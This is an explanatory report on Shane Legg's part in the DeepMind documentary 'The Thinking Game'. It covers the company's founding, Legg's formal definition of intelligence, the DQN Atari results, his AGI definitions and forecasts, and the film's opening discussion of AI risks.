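# Shane Legg in the documentary "The Thinking Game" (2024)

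## What is "The Thinking Game", and who is Shane Legg?

"The Thinking Game" is a feature documentary by the American director Greg Kohs about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the laboratory in 2014 and now runs it as Google DeepMind. The film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York on 7 June 2024. It covers the laboratory's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do, rather than one task such as playing chess. Legg helped bring that term into use and is now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist, but he appears only briefly in the film.

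Most of the film is about Hassabis. Kohs follows him from childhood chess tournaments to a teenage job at the games company Bullfrog, where he worked on "Theme Park", and then to DeepMind, whose programs learned to play simple video games such as Pong and Breakout, and later Go, chess and "StarCraft II". The main storyline is about AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold won CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry four months after the film's Tribeca premiere.

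### How the film came about

Kohs came to DeepMind through an earlier film. In 2016 the laboratory was preparing AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, for a match in Seoul against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. In an interview for Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, the producer Gary Krieg recalled that Hassabis asked whether Google Creative Lab, where Krieg was at the time, could send a camera crew. The Creative Lab had worked with Kohs before and trusted him with the job. The resulting film, "AlphaGo" (2017), was a Moxie Pictures production with Kohs as director and cameraman and Krieg among the producers.

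The two men then kept filming at the laboratory, over five years by Google's count. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that they could go wherever they wanted, provided they did not share one team's confidential work with another. Early on they met the small group working on protein folding. Kohs read up on the problem, learned that a solution might win a Nobel Prize, and added a card with a sketch of a medal to the production's notice board. They code-named the card "ABBA" so as not to jinx anything, and gave Hassabis that name when he asked what it was.

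Hassabis also gave them advice, which Krieg remembered as "Focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it." Kohs, who called himself clueless about much of the science, found that test audiences couldn't follow his early cuts, and he reduced the technical material. Elon University's notice for a 2024 campus screening, *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*, included a director's statement in which he described filming furrowed brows and distant gazes as a bridge between the science and the audience. This approach probably disadvantages Legg more than Hassabis, because Legg's best-known work before DeepMind is a mathematical definition of intelligence, and a film that focuses on motives and faces has little room for one.

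### How independent is it?

When Google announced the film's free release on YouTube, it did not say who had paid for the film or who had final cut. Kohs and Krieg discussed access and test screenings with Ain't It Cool News, but not money or editorial control.

Google DeepMind takes an interest in documentary work. In an undated job advertisement, *Archive Manager/Filmmaker (12 month FTC)*, the company sought someone for its Creative team to work closely with outside documentary makers and build a film archive, with a possible long-form film in mind. This suggests that the company would plan for a feature-length film about the laboratory, not just tolerate one, but it is no evidence about who controlled Kohs's edit.

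Kohs is not a company employee, though. He had previously made documentaries about a Neil Diamond tribute act and a champion sled-dog racer, and Tribeca selected this one for its programme. Outside firms also handle part of the distribution. For instance, schools and other groups can license a screening through ROCO Films' catalogue page for *The Thinking Game*. But the laboratory that is the film's subject invited Kohs in and gave him free access to its building, and Google now shows the film at no charge on the laboratory's own YouTube channel, so "authorised portrait" seems a fair description.

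At least one critic was much harsher. Next Best Picture's review, *THE THINKING GAME*, gave the film two out of ten, compared it to an advertisement, and objected that people worried about AI get only a few snippets of airtime. The reviewer plainly dislikes the technology, calling it a "truly terrible creation", so the score is weak evidence about the film-making. The complaint about airtime is more useful because anyone can check it against the film.

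All this limits what the film can show about Legg. It is good evidence that he made the remarks it includes, but the absence of a remark is weak evidence of anything. Kohs may have cut the remark for length, found it too technical, or never asked the question. The company may also have wanted it left out, and the public record doesn't show which of these happened.

### Release and audience

For almost eighteen months, the film followed the usual release path for a documentary. After Tribeca, it screened at other festivals and on campuses, then came to paid streaming on Amazon, iTunes and Google from 7 February 2025 and had a limited run in British cinemas from 21 March. The running time is 83 minutes according to The Film Collaborative's *The Thinking Game*, a page with the film's credits, and 84 minutes according to Apple TV's *The Thinking Game*.

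On 25 November 2025, Google made the film free on Google DeepMind's YouTube channel to mark the fifth anniversary of AlphaFold. By the end of December, Hassabis was celebrating 200 million views in four weeks. In January 2026 the total was approaching 300 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Ben Cohen, as retold by The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. It is not public whether these totals include views that Google bought through advertising, and a view doesn't mean that someone watched to the end. Even if far fewer people watched than these figures suggest, this is very likely the largest audience Legg has ever had.

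Most of that audience came for Hassabis, not Legg. Google's notice called Hassabis the "founder" of Google DeepMind and did not mention Legg or Suleyman, and Apple TV lists only Hassabis as the star. Ain't It Cool News did name Legg as a founder, but mistakenly listed the investor Peter Thiel as another instead of Suleyman.

### Shane Legg before and at DeepMind

Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand. He wrote his doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence" (2008), in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general-purpose learning. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability. Judging whether a machine has surpassed people requires a measure of intelligence that is not specific to humans, and much of the thesis concerns such a measure, which Legg and Hutter had developed together.

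They built it on reinforcement learning, which is training a system by trial and error to collect as much reward, such as game points, as it can. The system (the "agent") takes an action; its surroundings (the "environment") return an observation and some reward; the agent acts again. Legg and Hutter put the idea in words first: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula follows the words closely:

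Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces the environment, so it measures the environment's complexity. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the result, Υ, is the agent's intelligence.

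The measure gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program counts for at most 1/1,024 of a point, and one that takes a 20-bit program for at most about a millionth. But there are a great many simple environments, so an agent scores well only by coping with lots of different ones. In this sense the measure is about generality, and a chess program that is helpless at everything else gets credit for chess and almost nothing more.

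The formula has well-known weaknesses. No procedure can compute K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score, and the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so a contrived choice of language can change how agents rank. For viewers of the film, the thesis matters mainly because it dates from two years before DeepMind existed. Legg already had a precise account of what "general" should mean, written in terms of the agents and rewards that the laboratory would soon apply to video games.

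The term "artificial general intelligence" predates Legg's use of it. Mark Gubrud, an American researcher on military technology, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but it attracted little notice. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a collection of essays on machines with broad, human-like abilities, as opposed to the specialised programs that then dominated the field. Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel used the phrase for the book and for the conferences that followed, and it spread from there. Several people therefore have a claim to the term, and *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, is about right to call Legg one of its early proposers.

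The meaning of AGI has never quite settled. The synopsis at The Film Collaborative describes DeepMind as pursuing AI that "matches or surpasses human abilities on a wide range of tasks". DeepMind's own definition, as 凤凰网科技 reported it in September 2026, is stricter and requires a system to have all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, and Legg now deals with this gap by distinguishing minimal AGI from full AGI. Some of the film's reviewers missed that AGI was a goal. Next Best Picture summarised the story as Hassabis's effort to perfect the "use" of AGI, as if DeepMind already had it when Kohs was filming.

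Legg was DeepMind's first chief scientist and later took the title of Chief AGI Scientist. He still held it in mid-September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, which drew on the Financial Times. On 16 September the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which Legg heads jointly with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the institute is meant as a forum where people from Google and DeepMind can work with outside researchers. It covers subjects from science and education to policy and philosophy. The three heads signed the opening essay on the institute's website, with Legg's name first, and wrote that "we near AGI" and urgently need thinking from many disciplines about what it will mean.

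### What has changed since filming

In the film, Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind. He gave up that post on 5 August 2026 to become the company's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google announced the change in a post by Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

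Hassabis explained the move in terms that would fit the film. In a note to staff published in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life, felt it was "close at hand", and wanted time for the big picture. Nolan put more weight on the company's troubles. Its next flagship model was months late, and several senior people had left, including Jumper, who had gone to the rival laboratory Anthropic. The two explanations are compatible, and neither is detailed enough to show which mattered more.

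Gizmodo reported that Suleyman had left long before and now runs Microsoft's AI division. So of the three founders, Legg and Hassabis remain at Google DeepMind, and neither manages it day to day.

### Whose words are whose

The film's English subtitles do not name the speakers, and several people at DeepMind talk about AGI in similar terms. This report therefore attributes a line to Legg only where the line itself, a caption or a named source shows that he speaks it. It describes other lines only as said in the film.

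Dates need the same care because Kohs combined archival footage with interviews, as Taylor (2025) observed in *The Thinking Game (2024)*, a review written shortly before the British release. A clip from an old talk is evidence of what Legg thought when he gave it, possibly a decade or more before the premiere.

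## What does the film show of Legg's part in founding DeepMind?

The film covers the founding of DeepMind in about five minutes, starting shortly before the four-minute mark, and Hassabis tells much of the story. He had gone into neuroscience looking for ideas that would help with AI, and he thought somebody else in the same building must care about general intelligence. "And then Shane's name popped up," he says.

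The building, which nobody in the film names, was at University College London (UCL). Hassabis returned to academia in 2005 to study cognitive neuroscience there, according to Business Insider. Legg came later, as a postdoctoral researcher at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. According to Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg*, they first met in 2009.

### The archive clips

Kohs then cuts to a stage, where a host introduces Legg as a New Zealander who "trained in math and classical ballet". Legg asks whether machines are becoming more intelligent. He says computers are getting much faster, but it isn't clear that they are making progress in general intelligence.

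This is very probably the Singularity Summit of August 2010, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), lists a talk by Legg called "Universal measures of intelligence". Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post of 17 August, calls it the most interesting talk of the conference. According to the post, Legg presented a test that could automatically score AI programs on more than 1,000 environments, and said he had done much of the work on it in the previous week. The only evidence for this match is the talk's subject, since a talk about measuring machine intelligence could well open with the question Legg asks in the clip.

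At the same conference, Hassabis gave a talk titled "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". About a minute and a half after Legg's clip, a speaker in the film says he will talk about neuroscience and how it might help "us build AGI". This is almost certainly the start of Hassabis's talk.

A further clip, at about 4:27, is harder to trace to a particular talk. The speaker promises to cover different approaches to building AGI and says that he and "my colleague Demis Hassabis" are looking at ideas from theoretical neuroscience. Legg is the obvious candidate, and he gave at least two talks in his Gatsby years that would fit. One was a seminar in Oxford, which he described in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* as an argument that the brain offers useful design insights for AGI. The other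 appears in an events listing, Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*. Its programme included a computable approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an optimal agent, followed by the question of whether the brain can teach us anything useful for building an AI. The second talk fits a little better because the speaker in the clip promises several approaches, but the clip may come from a different event.

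Kohs places the clip of Legg on stage right after Hassabis's line about hearing his name, so a viewer could easily think it shows the moment Hassabis discovered him. But if the footage is from the 2010 Summit, the two had known each other since 2009 and were both listed as speakers.

### Why a company?

Hassabis says he and Legg knew that "no one in academia" would support them. AI was almost an embarrassing word in academic circles, he says, and academics thought anyone who admitted to working on it clearly wasn't a serious scientist. So he "convinced Shane" that they should start a company.

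This is probably exaggerated, at least for Legg. According to Oxford Martin School, he had a research post at UCL and had received a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, and the Oxford seminar was a talk about AGI at a major university. Academia was paying him and giving him an audience, but it could hardly have given him the huge amounts of money and "lots and lots of compute" that a voice in the film lists a few seconds later. That seems to me the better reason for starting a company, and it doesn't depend on how rude other scientists were about AI.

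The film gives only one side of the conversation. No line in the sequence that is identifiably Legg's explains how he came round to the idea or whether he took much convincing. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby interviewed both Legg and Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), his 480-page book on Hassabis and DeepMind. According to a reviewer of the book in Millicosm's *Book Review*, Hassabis needed a team, but his old friend David Silver still felt burned by the failure of Elixir, the games studio where they had worked together, and Hassabis turned to Legg instead. In the film, too, Hassabis does the recruiting.

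### How they found Peter Thiel

The two accounts differ on how the company raised money. In the film, one speaker compares investing in it to buying a lottery ticket, since AGI might not even be possible. A venture capitalist says he looks at 700 to 1,000 projects a year and funds about eight. Hassabis recalls telling investors at length about the brain and the most important thing of all time, only for them to ask what the product was, a question he found "prosaic". The founders needed someone who would invest because the idea was "really cool". The film then introduces Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and an early backer of Facebook. Thiel was the first big investor, but nobody in the film explains how the founders reached him.

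According to Millicosm, Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel through Legg's contacts. Legg connected Hassabis to a circle that included Hutter, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on superintelligence. When the two travelled to America to look for seed capital, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

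*DeepMind往事* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a shorter account that omits Legg's introduction. It says that Hassabis reached Thiel through the Summit, which Thiel sponsored. Its writer had gone through both the biography and the documentary.

Some independent evidence supports the longer version. According to the notice on Upcoming, Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence after finishing his doctorate. The Singularity Institute was Yudkowsky's organisation, and it ran the Summits. So Legg was already known in that circle before Hassabis met it. This doesn't prove that Legg made the introduction, but it makes the story easy to believe.

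I think this is the most serious gap in the film's account of Legg. Viewers learn that Hassabis turned Legg's research interest into a company, but not that Legg knew the people who could lead them to an investor. The clip of Legg on stage appears to come from the conference where they did so. If so, Kohs had footage from that conference and used it only to introduce Legg.

### Money, London and secrecy

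The film gives no figure for Thiel's investment. Huxiu reports that he paid $2.3 million for nearly half of the shares, which would value the whole company at about $5 million. According to Huxiu, Thiel did not strongly believe in AGI and invested mainly because he liked bets that other people rejected. The film similarly portrays him as someone who suspects that the opposite of what everyone says is quite possibly true.

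That habit also had a drawback, which the film leaves out. By late 2012, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Thiel would not invest further because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, and it seems inconsistent with Hassabis's memory of AI as an embarrassing word only a few years earlier. Perhaps opinion changed quickly that year, when a neural network called AlexNet did strikingly well at recognising images.

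Other investors, including Elon Musk, filled the gap. In a clip of a talk shown in the film, the speaker calls Musk his "favorite new person who's an investor" and says that Musk hadn't thought much about AI until they chatted. According to Huxiu, Musk invested $5 million after Thiel connected him with Hassabis. A further round in 2013 raised $25 million, more than half of it from Solina Chau, investing on behalf of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. Neither Chau nor Li is mentioned in the film.

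The film and Mallaby's biography agree on the choice of London, though the film makes it sound more calculated. Thiel wanted the company in Silicon Valley because he thought the talent was there. In the film, the reply is that Cambridge, Oxford and UCL were training excellent people, and that a place where everybody founds a company each year and drops it if it fails is wrong for long-term research. Pride plays a larger part in Mallaby's version. As quoted by AI Book Review, Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia, and Hassabis said he wanted to show that Britain could produce a deep-tech company, adding, "I guess I was rooting for the underdog." Millicosm suspects that Mallaby, who is English, exaggerates how strange the choice was, and jokes that he makes London sound like Kathmandu. Neither account gives Legg's opinion.

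The company then spent two years in what the film calls "total stealth mode", with no website and a secret office address. One job candidate messaged his wife to say exactly where he was going, in case the interview was a scam and someone kidnapped him. The founders' ambitions were less secret than the company, since both men had talked about their work at a conference in 2010 and the organisers had put the videos online.

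### Two founders or three?

The film's account of the founding leaves out Suleyman, the third founder. Nobody in the film says his name, and he isn't in the cast list with Mansel Stimpson's review for Film Review Daily. Legg is second in that list, after Hassabis.

It isn't public why the film leaves out Suleyman. He had left for a competitor by the time it came out, and his relations with Hassabis were poor. AI Book Review singles him out among the colleagues with whom Hassabis fell out, and Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026) lists Hassabis's "estranged cofounder" among Mallaby's sources, a description that hardly fits Legg. Perhaps Kohs asked him and he refused, or perhaps his material was cut. Leaving him out also makes for a simpler story about two men obsessed with AGI, because he had played a different part from the other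 two. In Millicosm's summary, Legg talked about radical life extension and Hassabis dreamed of solving protein folding, while Suleyman talked to nurses and found that they needed better pagers.

Suleyman's absence from the film helps Legg, who appears as one of two founders rather than one of three. Almost 27 minutes in, a voice says that "Demis and myself" always planned to fill DeepMind with brilliant scientists. The speaker sounds like a founder and, since Suleyman is absent, is probably Legg. Other accounts pair Hassabis with Suleyman instead. In 2024, Business Insider wrote that Hassabis founded the company with Suleyman, his childhood friend, and then added that Legg "was also a cofounder".

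### Legg's share of the film

Legg has a much smaller part in the film than Hassabis, though. People say "Shane" six times and "Demis" close to thirty. Five of the six come in the first eleven minutes: Hassabis's line about the name popping up, the host's introduction, the remark about academia, the decision to start a company, and a low point in the Atari work when someone, presumably Hassabis, tells Legg that they may simply be wrong. No one says his name again for more than an hour.

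The difference is larger still in the film's coverage of their earlier lives. Hassabis's childhood chess, his time at Bullfrog and his years at Cambridge take up roughly thirteen and a half minutes, and his parents, his old boss and his college friends help tell the story. Legg's life before DeepMind gets about four seconds, in a single sentence from the host about New Zealand, mathematics and ballet. The film leaves out much that is relevant to the company. Legg had worked as a software engineer, mostly for American firms specialising in AI, according to the notice on Upcoming, and returned to academia only in 2003.

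When the film reaches the sale to Google, it shows a news clip in which the broadcaster names Hassabis alone as the founder. Nobody in the film corrects the mistake.

Hassabis gives Legg more credit. Near the end, at 1:17:41, he says everybody has now realised what "Shane and I have known for more than 20 years": that AI will be the most important thing humanity ever invents. They had met only about fifteen years before the premiere, so he must mean that each of them believed it before they met. This is the closest anyone in the film comes to saying that Legg already had the idea when he met Hassabis. Millicosm likewise calls Legg a believer "long before he met Demis".

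British reviewers mostly overlooked Legg. Taylor, writing for Filmuforia, took the subject to be Hassabis's "extraordinary life" and said that he founded DeepMind, mentioning no other founder. The Reviews Hub named two subjects, Hassabis and John Jumper, and called DeepMind "their company", though Jumper joined years after Legg helped found it. Stimpson, by contrast, thought the film was mainly about the work of Hassabis and his colleagues, and that the material on Hassabis's life was welcome but never the focal point, yet he mentioned Legg only in his cast list.

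It would be unfair to blame Kohs for most of this. He was making a film about Hassabis, and time spent on Legg's youth in New Zealand would have left less for other subjects, perhaps AlphaFold. He also arrived years after the founding, so he had to reconstruct it from old talks and people's memories. Legg may not have been an easy subject either, since the journalist Sam Shead once called him DeepMind's "elusive third cofounder" in a headline. Mallaby, who had a whole book to fill, also focused on Hassabis. Millicosm jokes that the book's three protagonists are all Hassabis, whom Mallaby spent more than thirty hours talking to.

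But this defence works better for the missing biography than for the missing account of how the founders met Thiel, which is part of the company's story whoever the film is about. Kohs could have explained it in one sentence, which would have taken no longer than the fifteen seconds or so he spends on what sort of man Thiel is.

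## What does Legg mean by AGI in the film?

Legg's definition of AGI takes up about half a minute of the film. It comes straight after the "Demis and myself" remark at 26:51 about hiring brilliant scientists. "By definition, the 'G' in AGI is about generality," the speaker says. He imagines an agent that can talk with people and solve problems it "hasn't seen before". He finds the breadth and flexibility of human thinking incredible.

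Judging by the definition, this is almost certainly Legg. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, he said that "the G in AGI" was the part he found interesting and praised the human mind for its flexibility and generality.

The film has two other definitions, and neither has an identifiable speaker. About seven and a half minutes in, a presenter says that DeepMind's mission is to build the world's first "general learning machine", stressing both "general" and "learning". At 59:58 a voice says that "full AGI" will be able to do any cognitive task a person can do, potentially at a far greater scale. Legg is a natural guess for the second speaker because "full AGI" is one of his terms, but a colleague could easily have picked it up from him.

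These definitions differ slightly. The mission statement requires the machine to learn, while the line about full AGI concerns only what the machine can do. Legg's remark about unseen problems is closer to the mission statement.

### How to measure generality

Legg had a much more exact version of this idea long before Kohs met him. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other researchers had in common. Most involved an individual pursuing a goal in surroundings not fully known in advance. Legg and Hutter based their formula on this common core. It adds up an agent's expected rewards across all environments, halving an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program.

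A toy example shows why a specialist does badly. Suppose only five environments exist: four simple games, each needing a 3-bit program, and chess, needing 10 bits. (Real chess would need far more bits, which would reduce its weight further.) A chess program plays perfect chess and earns a little reward in the other games by luck. A generalist is hopeless at chess but fairly good at the simple games.

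| Environment | Weight | Chess program's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four simple games | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.051** | **0.25** |

The generalist scores about five times as much, mostly because of the weights. If the simple games also needed 10 bits each, the generalist would still win, but the scores would be closer, at 2/1,024 and 1.4/1,024. If it then collected 0.3 in each game instead of 0.5, it would lose.

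Legg and Hutter made the same comparison using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They compared it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, repeats the best action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. They ranked the crude learner higher because it would pick up simple patterns in a great many environments. They noted that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

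They defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They wanted a measure that rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection seems serious. Intelligence tests may favour simple patterns, but it doesn't follow that the problems an agent will meet are mostly simple, and in the toy example the choice of weights can decide which agent wins.

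The formula does not refer to people. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in processing sensory information. In the film, by contrast, Legg takes the breadth of human abilities as his model of generality.

He went on working on the measure at DeepMind. Nobody can compute the exact score, so Legg and Veness built a prototype test, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The test draws programs at random, runs them as environments and averages an agent's results. They argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers would lack reliable ways to measure progress towards general machines. Legg asks about the same problem in the archive clip near the start of the film.

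### Was the Atari system a general intelligence?

The film's main early evidence of generality is DQN, the system that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. At 12:33 an unidentified speaker says it was "in many respects" the first thing one could call a general intelligence.

DQN uses the last few frames of a game to estimate the future score that would follow each possible joystick action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. It also stores its past moves and trains on random samples of them, which is called experience replay. When the researchers switched this off, performance deteriorated severely, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

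Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, including Legg and Hassabis, published the full results in Nature in February 2015. They tested DQN on 49 games (a speaker in the film rounds this up to 50) and compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. They set random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

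DQN got above 75% on 29 of the 49 games. It reached 1,327% on Breakout and 132% on Pong, but only 13% on Ms. Pac-Man and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. The film's line "human level or sometimes better" is therefore fair for only about three-fifths of the games.

The film is also misleading about how much a single system could do. A speaker says that, like a human, "you have to use the same brain to play all the games," but Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. The design and settings stayed the same, yet the network that had mastered Breakout couldn't play Pong. A few minutes later, viewers hear that DQN could "train itself from scratch" on a new game, which is accurate but easy to miss.

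Separate training matters less under Legg's formula than one might expect, though, because an agent enters each environment with no history there, and so the formula assesses the learning procedure. DQN used the same procedure throughout and handled dozens of games, whereas a finished Breakout network on its own is as much a specialist as Deep Blue. The word "first" is harder to defend, because the crude learner from 2007 is general in the same limited sense. DQN's real advance was learning so many games so well from raw pixels.

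DQN also learned extremely slowly. It trained on about 38 days' worth of play per game, while the tester had two hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since the tester already had years of experience of games and of the world. But Legg and Hutter had described intelligence as the ability to adapt and learn "as quickly as possible", and DQN was far worse at that than a person.

### From games to the internet

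For the next half-hour or so, the film still presents games and simulated worlds as the main route to AGI. At 27:33 a speaker explains that people learn from their environment, so simulated environments are one way to create an AGI. At 1:03:14, an unidentified speaker describes a different approach, in which a system learns from all the human knowledge on the internet. Such a system would know "a significant portion of everything humans can do", and the speaker now thinks that this "might just work". Around this remark, Kohs shows people chatting with an assistant called Alpha about paintings and physics. Alpha looks much more like the agent Legg imagined than DQN does, because people can have a conversation with it.

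But the other half of Legg's description becomes harder to check, because it is difficult to say which problems are new to a system that has read much of the internet. *Universal Intelligence* touches on this when it discusses a 1921 definition of intelligence based on knowledge. Legg and Hutter asked whether a library or the internet would be intelligent, and answered that knowledge isn't enough unless something can use it effectively for a purpose. They also wrote that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of "experience, rather than intelligence". On that view, a chatbot's quick and correct answer may show only that its training covered the subject.

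Alpha's errors illustrate the problem. In the opening scene it says it is "able to learn", then mistakes a squash racket for a badminton racket. The person holding the racket corrects Alpha, but a few seconds later it calls it a badminton racket again.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

Legg's later definition avoids much of this difficulty because it is based on what people can do. He told Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. A system below that bar would still fail at things we expect of people, and a much higher bar would mean that many people didn't qualify as generally intelligent either. The definition still includes learning, but as one of the things people typically do. In December 2025 he said current systems were poor at learning new skills over an extended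 period, as someone does in a new job. He said they also had trouble reasoning about pictures, such as telling whether a car was small or just far away.

He proposed a test in two stages. The system would first attempt perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and could even look inside the system to find one.

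This test is demanding, perhaps more so than the word "minimal" suggests. Few people are typical at everything, so many would presumably fail some part of it. The second stage still makes sense, because it prevents a developer from training a system on a known list of tasks and then claiming success. It also fits Legg's remark about unseen problems much better than a fixed exam would.

Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new theories in physics or great symphonies. The line at 59:58 could describe either minimal or full AGI, since the person in "any cognitive task a person can do" could be an ordinary person or Einstein. A system doesn't have to meet the minimal standard before it does anything exceptional. Legg expected AI to reach professional level and beyond in areas like coding and mathematics while still catching up with ordinary people elsewhere.

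"Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues, had already set out a more detailed scale. It rates systems by how well they perform, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and separately by whether they are narrow or general. It classes AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. Legg also told Fry that AlphaFold was very impactful but "very, very narrow". AlphaFold, the film's central achievement, is therefore not an example of the AGI that DeepMind set out to build.

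Superintelligence is the stage beyond full AGI, and a speaker in the film says humans can no more imagine it than a gorilla can imagine Einstein's work. Legg told Fry that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had significant problems, but he is confident that it is possible, mainly because of hardware. The brain uses about 20 watts, while a data centre can use 200 million. Signals in the brain travel at about 30 metres per second, and light is ten million times faster. This is good evidence that the brain is not a physical limit on intelligence, but it gives little indication of how soon anyone will find the algorithms to take advantage of the difference.

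### The missing forecast

Legg gives no date for AGI in the film. The closest the film comes to a forecast is in a conversation at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where a speaker, evidently Hassabis, estimates that AGI needs about a dozen more big breakthroughs and says he hopes to see it in his lifetime.

Legg has been far more specific outside the film about when he expects AGI. According to the episode notes for his 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he expected AGI around 2028. In December 2025 he gave Fry a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said the prediction was on his blog from 2009. He thought full AGI would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, and probably within a decade. A viewer who knows only the film's phrase "full AGI" could easily think the 2028 date refers to full AGI rather than minimal AGI.

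He had not changed the estimate by September 2026, when he spoke to the Financial Times. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both said that AGI was here. According to 凤凰网科技, Legg thought this was premature. He also doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. But he and his co-directors at the DeepMind Institute evidently don't expect a long wait. Their launch essay says that current systems still fail at some basic tasks and that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

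Fry praised Legg for staying "incredibly consistent". His 50% forecast has stayed the same, but it now implies a much higher chance that minimal AGI will arrive in any given year. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, and the chance is the same in every year, the forecast implied about 3.6% a year in 2009 and about 26% a year in September 2026, with little more than two years left. This doesn't show that Legg changed his mind, because he could have expected progress to speed up all along.

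## What does the film say about the risks of AGI, and how does that compare with Legg's own record?

Most of the film's warnings come in two passages, which together last about six and a half minutes, or 8% of the film. The first starts about 34 minutes in and is mainly about weapons and surveillance. The second comes after the one-hour mark and is about AGI itself. Nothing in the dialogue of either passage identifies Legg as a speaker.

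### Weapons, surveillance and Oppenheimer

Kohs intercuts the first passage with a live match between AlphaStar, DeepMind's "StarCraft II" program, and a professional player called MaNa. StarCraft is a war game, and one speaker admits that people who grew up as gamers may see only fun where the public sees something militaristic. The next line is "You can't look at gunpowder and only make a firecracker." Speakers then worry about surveillance and about wars too fast for humans to comprehend. At 35:12 a voice asks how you "keep power forever" over something much more powerful than you. Here the danger would come from the AI itself rather than from the people using it, but the conversation soon returns to misuse.

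An interviewer asks about a promise DeepMind obtained from Google, at the time of the sale, to keep its technology out of military surveillance. The man who answers, evidently Hassabis, confirms the promise. He calls technology "neutral in itself" and autonomous weapons "just a very bad idea".

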